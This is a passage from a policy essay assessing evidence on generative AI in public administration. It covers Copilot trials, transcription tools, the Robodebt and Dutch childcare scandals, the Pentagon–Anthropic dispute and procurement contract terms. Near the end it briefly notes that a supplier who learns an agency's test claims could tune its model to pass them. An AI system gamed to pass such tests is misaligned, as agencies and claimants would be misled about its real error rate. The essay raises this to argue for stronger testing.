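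The department found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity, but measuring productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it. It interviewed only six colleagues without licences, who had not noticed any improvement in the work of those with them.

### Better-designed studies

A randomised trial at the Central Bank of Ireland avoids some of these problems. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a trial in which 143 staff, about 7% of the bank's workforce, did two typical tasks. Staff with AI answered questions about complex documents 34% faster, and their answers scored 17% higher. They were no faster at data analysis, and their work scored 12% lower on quality. The British department saw the same pattern in a much smaller sample, so the models of that time probably were better at helping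 with documents than with data analysis.

The strongest British evaluation of Copilot is *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, published in January 2026 by the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits. The department surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without, then adjusted for differences in their jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users also rated their job satisfaction about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

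The comparison group makes this estimate more credible than the 26-minute estimate, but staff got licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues, nobody measured their work beforehand, and the savings were again self-reported. The trial also left out frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, so it is a poor guide to what AI would do for someone who handles claims.

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed 3,362 public workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Of those who used AI, 79% said it had made them more productive, but only 29% said it had led their employers to expect more of them. If AI had greatly increased workers' output, managers would probably have noticed and asked for more. The respondents came from a paid online panel, so they may use technology more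 than most public workers do.

### From saved minutes to better service

Self-reported time savings may not reach the public, partly because people can misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken, as did the experienced programmers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them by about 20%. Civil servants may make the same mistake. In a British government trial, users of AI coding assistants reported saving 56 minutes a day, but Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* reports the evaluators' warning that optimism might have inflated the figure.

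Checking Copilot's output used up some of the time it saved in Australia's 2024 trial, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. About 40% of users in the trial said they had moved time to more valuable work. In Britain, some staff at the Department for Business and Trade used the time they saved for strategic work, while others attended training sessions or took a walk at lunch, so not all of it went toward shortening the public's wait for decisions.

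Even if staff make good use of the time AI saves them, a service may speed up little when most of the delay lies elsewhere. Suppose a benefit claim takes 20 days: 14 waiting for the claimant's documents, 4 waiting for a caseworker and 2 while someone writes and checks the decision letter. If AI halved the last stage, staff could truthfully report that letters take half as long, but the claimant would still wait 19 days, only 5% less than before.

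Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day, but saving that time reduces a department's spending only if the department then employs fewer people or pays for less overtime. The government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, mentioned the Copilot result alongside a drive to save £45 billion, but the trial didn't measure any reduction in spending.

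Justice Transcribe, a British tool that records and summarises probation officers' meetings, is a better test because it has reached frontline staff. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* reports that more than 12,000 officers have access and that the tool summarised over 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and mid-September 2026. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, estimates that it could save 450,000 staff hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

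That figure would be about 37 hours for each officer, or roughly ten minutes a working day. But the ministry calculated the savings by multiplying the number of meetings by about ten minutes. According to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*, the ministry calls the result illustrative, and the calculation ignores the quality of the summaries. A summary that left out a threat would still count as ten minutes saved.

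The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* describes the tool's purpose as giving officers more time to protect the public and rehabilitate offenders. A good evaluation would therefore compare missed warnings, completed rehabilitation programmes and reoffending between offices that got the tool early and those that got it late. There is little chance left to make that comparison, because 12,000 officers already use the tool.

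The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils about AI transcription tools. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that many said the tools saved time, but that councils' assessments put efficiency ahead of what happened to the people in their care. The social workers also disagreed about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them.

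Some agencies don't collect even basic evidence about whether their AI tools help people. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, June 2026) examined whether chatbots at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, were helping taxpayers, but auditors couldn't work out how often the chatbots solved a problem. According to MeriTalk, the agency asked two survey questions after each automated chat, but officials told the auditors that they didn't collect or review the answers. The chatbots may be older systems rather than frontier AI, but a better model wouldn't have fixed the agency's failure to use the survey.

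### Research on organisational change

Many of these problems come from how offices organise their work. *AI-augmented government transformation* (2025), by Luca Tangi, Paula Rodriguez Müller and Marijn Janssen, treats AI in public administration as a change to the organisation as well as to its technology. Xavier summarises the paper as finding that governments benefit only when they also change their structures, oversight rules and culture. In the benefits example, the 14-day wait for documents matters far more than the letter, and a clearer claim form could shorten it.

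Electrified factories had the same problem until their owners reorganised the work. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) recounts that they at first used an electric motor only to turn the central shaft that a steam engine had turned. Using Copilot to write the same number of letters faster is much like this, because it adds a new tool without reorganising the work.

A department must also decide where to put the people who build and test its AI. In a qualitative study, *Organizing public sector AI adoption* (2024), Friso Selten and Bram Klievink found that public organisations struggle to combine innovation with their established ways of working. Some respond by setting up separate data teams, while others integrate AI work into ordinary departments. The two arrangements face different barriers and need different kinds of support.

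A separate team at a benefits agency could experiment without having to work on the daily backlog, but it might build a tool that caseworkers don't want. A team that sits with caseworkers would understand their problems better, but managers might assign it to claims whenever the queue grew. The agency could start with a separate team and move its members into the claims offices once a tool works. The study doesn't show that either arrangement is generally better, so copying another department's structure would be risky.

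Staff often start using AI before their employers adopt it. In the EU countries that Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed, 65% of respondents used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Hill cites a survey of 1,265 British civil servants in which 30% used AI, and 59% of those at least sometimes used tools their department hadn't provided. One person using a chatbot privately can write emails faster, but can't redesign a claim form or change who approves a payment. This may partly explain why so many users report gains while so few managers have raised their expectations.

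### Two failures of automated administration

Two older scandals show how much harm automation can do when it affects decisions about money. Neither involved frontier AI.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme searched for benefit overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the system divided a year's income evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, although the person owed nothing.

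People then had to prove the debt was wrong, often with payslips from years before. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people this way and collected roughly A$750 million before it had to refund the money.

The scheme went ahead although government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages like this would require a change in the law, according to the royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023. From 2017, tribunal members hearing appeals ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt, but the government neither challenged those rulings nor applied them to other people's cases. The tribunal didn't publish the rulings, so most people with a debt never learned of them. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 but didn't settle whether the scheme was lawful, and the commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. The scheme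 collapsed only after the government conceded a Federal Court case in November 2019.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to choose which applications officials should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using citizenship this way was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials could see that an application had a high risk score but not why, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

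Much of the harm came from the penalty. A parent who couldn't document a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefits, which could be more than €10,000. Appeals didn't help much because the highest administrative court accepted this harsh reading of the law until October 2019. In 2017, a legal adviser at the tax authority warned that it had treated a group of parents wrongly, but her superiors set the warning aside. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

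Better models would have helped with parts of this. One reason for averaging was that checking each case by hand took too long, and an AI agent that could read payslips quickly would have removed it. A more accurate fraud model would also have flagged fewer innocent parents, though perhaps still many. Suppose 1% of 100,000 families are committing fraud, and a model catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest families. It flags 900 guilty families and 4,950 innocent ones. A better model that catches the same 900 but flags only 1% of the honest families still flags 990 innocent ones, more than half of its total.

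Better models wouldn't have fixed the other failures. The Australian government had legal warnings and went ahead anyway. Dutch officials stopped payments to hundreds of customers of a single childcare agency, and they hadn't needed a model to choose that agency for investigation. A very capable AI agent might have made things worse by sending more persuasive letters to people who owed nothing. The people affected needed a lawful rule, an appeal that could stop the whole practice and an auditor with access to the legal advice.

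### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also lose an effective tool in a dispute with its supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The label, which is meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems, restricts the use of Claude in defence work.

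Anthropic argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that surveillance law doesn't yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered data into a picture of someone's life. It also said the designation punished it for making these arguments. The Pentagon replied that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private company shouldn't add its own limits. It also said that a supplier that could still influence a model after selling it could interfere with an operation.

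The courts have disagreed, partly because the government made two designations under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the other 2–1, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

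The Pentagon is right that soldiers shouldn't have to wonder whether an AI supplier will object to a mission halfway through. But the same concern would apply to almost any supplier that hosts or updates its own model, including the ones that replaced Anthropic. The risk depends more on where the model runs and who can change it than on what the company has said about weapons. If the Pentagon runs a fixed copy on its own servers and approves each update, the supplier has much less power over the model.

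Anthropic's two restrictions may be wise, but voters can't remove the people who wrote them, and another supplier might choose much worse ones. Legislators are better placed to set such limits. Until they do, a buyer that dislikes a supplier's conditions can refuse to sign, which is a much milder response than labelling the supplier a security risk.

The president's order to stop using Anthropic's products also applied to civilian agencies, which had no part in the dispute. By the autumn, other parts of the government were making new deals with the company. An agency that had rebuilt its work around Claude could have gone through two disruptive changes in a year for reasons unrelated to how well Claude performed.

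### How far the trials support fast adoption

Most of the British and Australian results come from AI that is now out of date. Even GPT-5 came out months after the main Copilot trial ended, and the time horizon on software tasks has since grown from about two hours to about 40 hours. Today's models would probably do much better at the spreadsheet work that Copilot failed at in 2024, so the trials probably understate what a new assistant can do.

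Publication is slow as well. The Department for Business and Trade tested Redbox, an AI tool it had built, until March 2025, but published its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), on 28 September 2026. A government that waits for reports like this will always be reading about old models. It could instead have a standing group of offices test each new version on the same tasks and publish the results within weeks.

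The evidence is good enough to support fast adoption of cheap writing and transcription tools. If a licence costs £20 a month and an official's time costs £30 an hour, the licence pays for itself by freeing 40 minutes of useful work a month, or about two minutes a working day. Even if the real gain were only a tenth of the 26 minutes a day that users reported, the licence would be worth buying. Users also see each draft before anyone acts on it, so most errors should do little harm if users check the drafts.

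The same evidence is almost no help in judging AI agents that decide claims. No Copilot trial measured how often an agent wrongly refuses a claim, or whether the claimant then manages to appeal. Esnaashari and colleagues found that workers used generative AI least for dealing directly with the public, so there is less experience to draw on where mistakes would do the most harm. Newer models may be good enough for some of this work, but an agency would have to run a trial on its own claims to find out.

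### Contract terms that limit the damage

An agency can't know how well a product will work in three years, but it can make a bad guess cheaper. Four terms would help most:

| Term | What the contract could say | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | The agency can leave on 30 days' notice without a fee, and the supplier hands over all records in a form that rivals can use | A product that disappoints, or a better one that appears |
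| Audit access | The agency, its auditors and appeal bodies can see the logs and the information behind each recommendation | Risk scores that nobody can explain or challenge |
| Re-testing | The old version stays in service until the new one passes the agency's tests | An update that makes decisions worse |
| Permitted uses | Both sides settle disputed uses before signing, and give notice before ending access | A sudden loss of the tool during a quarrel |

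Re-testing is the easiest of these to neglect, because a supplier can change a model without the agency noticing. The US government's new clause requires suppliers to report harmful changes within seven days. That is useful, but an agency with 10,000 claims a month would process about 2,300 in that time. Testing the changed model before using it would be safer.

Suppose the agency runs each update on its 500 test claims and rejects any that makes ten or more serious errors. It will wrongly reject an update with a true serious-error rate of 1% about 3% of the time, and will reject one whose rate has risen to 3% about 93% of the time. The agency should replace some of the claims regularly, because a supplier that learned which claims were used could tune its product to pass.

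These terms have drawbacks. Suppliers will charge more to keep old versions running, and an urgent security fix can't always wait for a test. Audit access also needs limits, since logs of benefit claims contain private information. Small agencies would probably need a central purchasing body to get these terms for them.

The government itself chose Robodebt's unlawful method, so no contract would have stopped it. Claimants would have been better protected if the department had published its legal advice before the scheme began, and if a tribunal ruling against one debt had required officials to recheck every debt calculated the same way.
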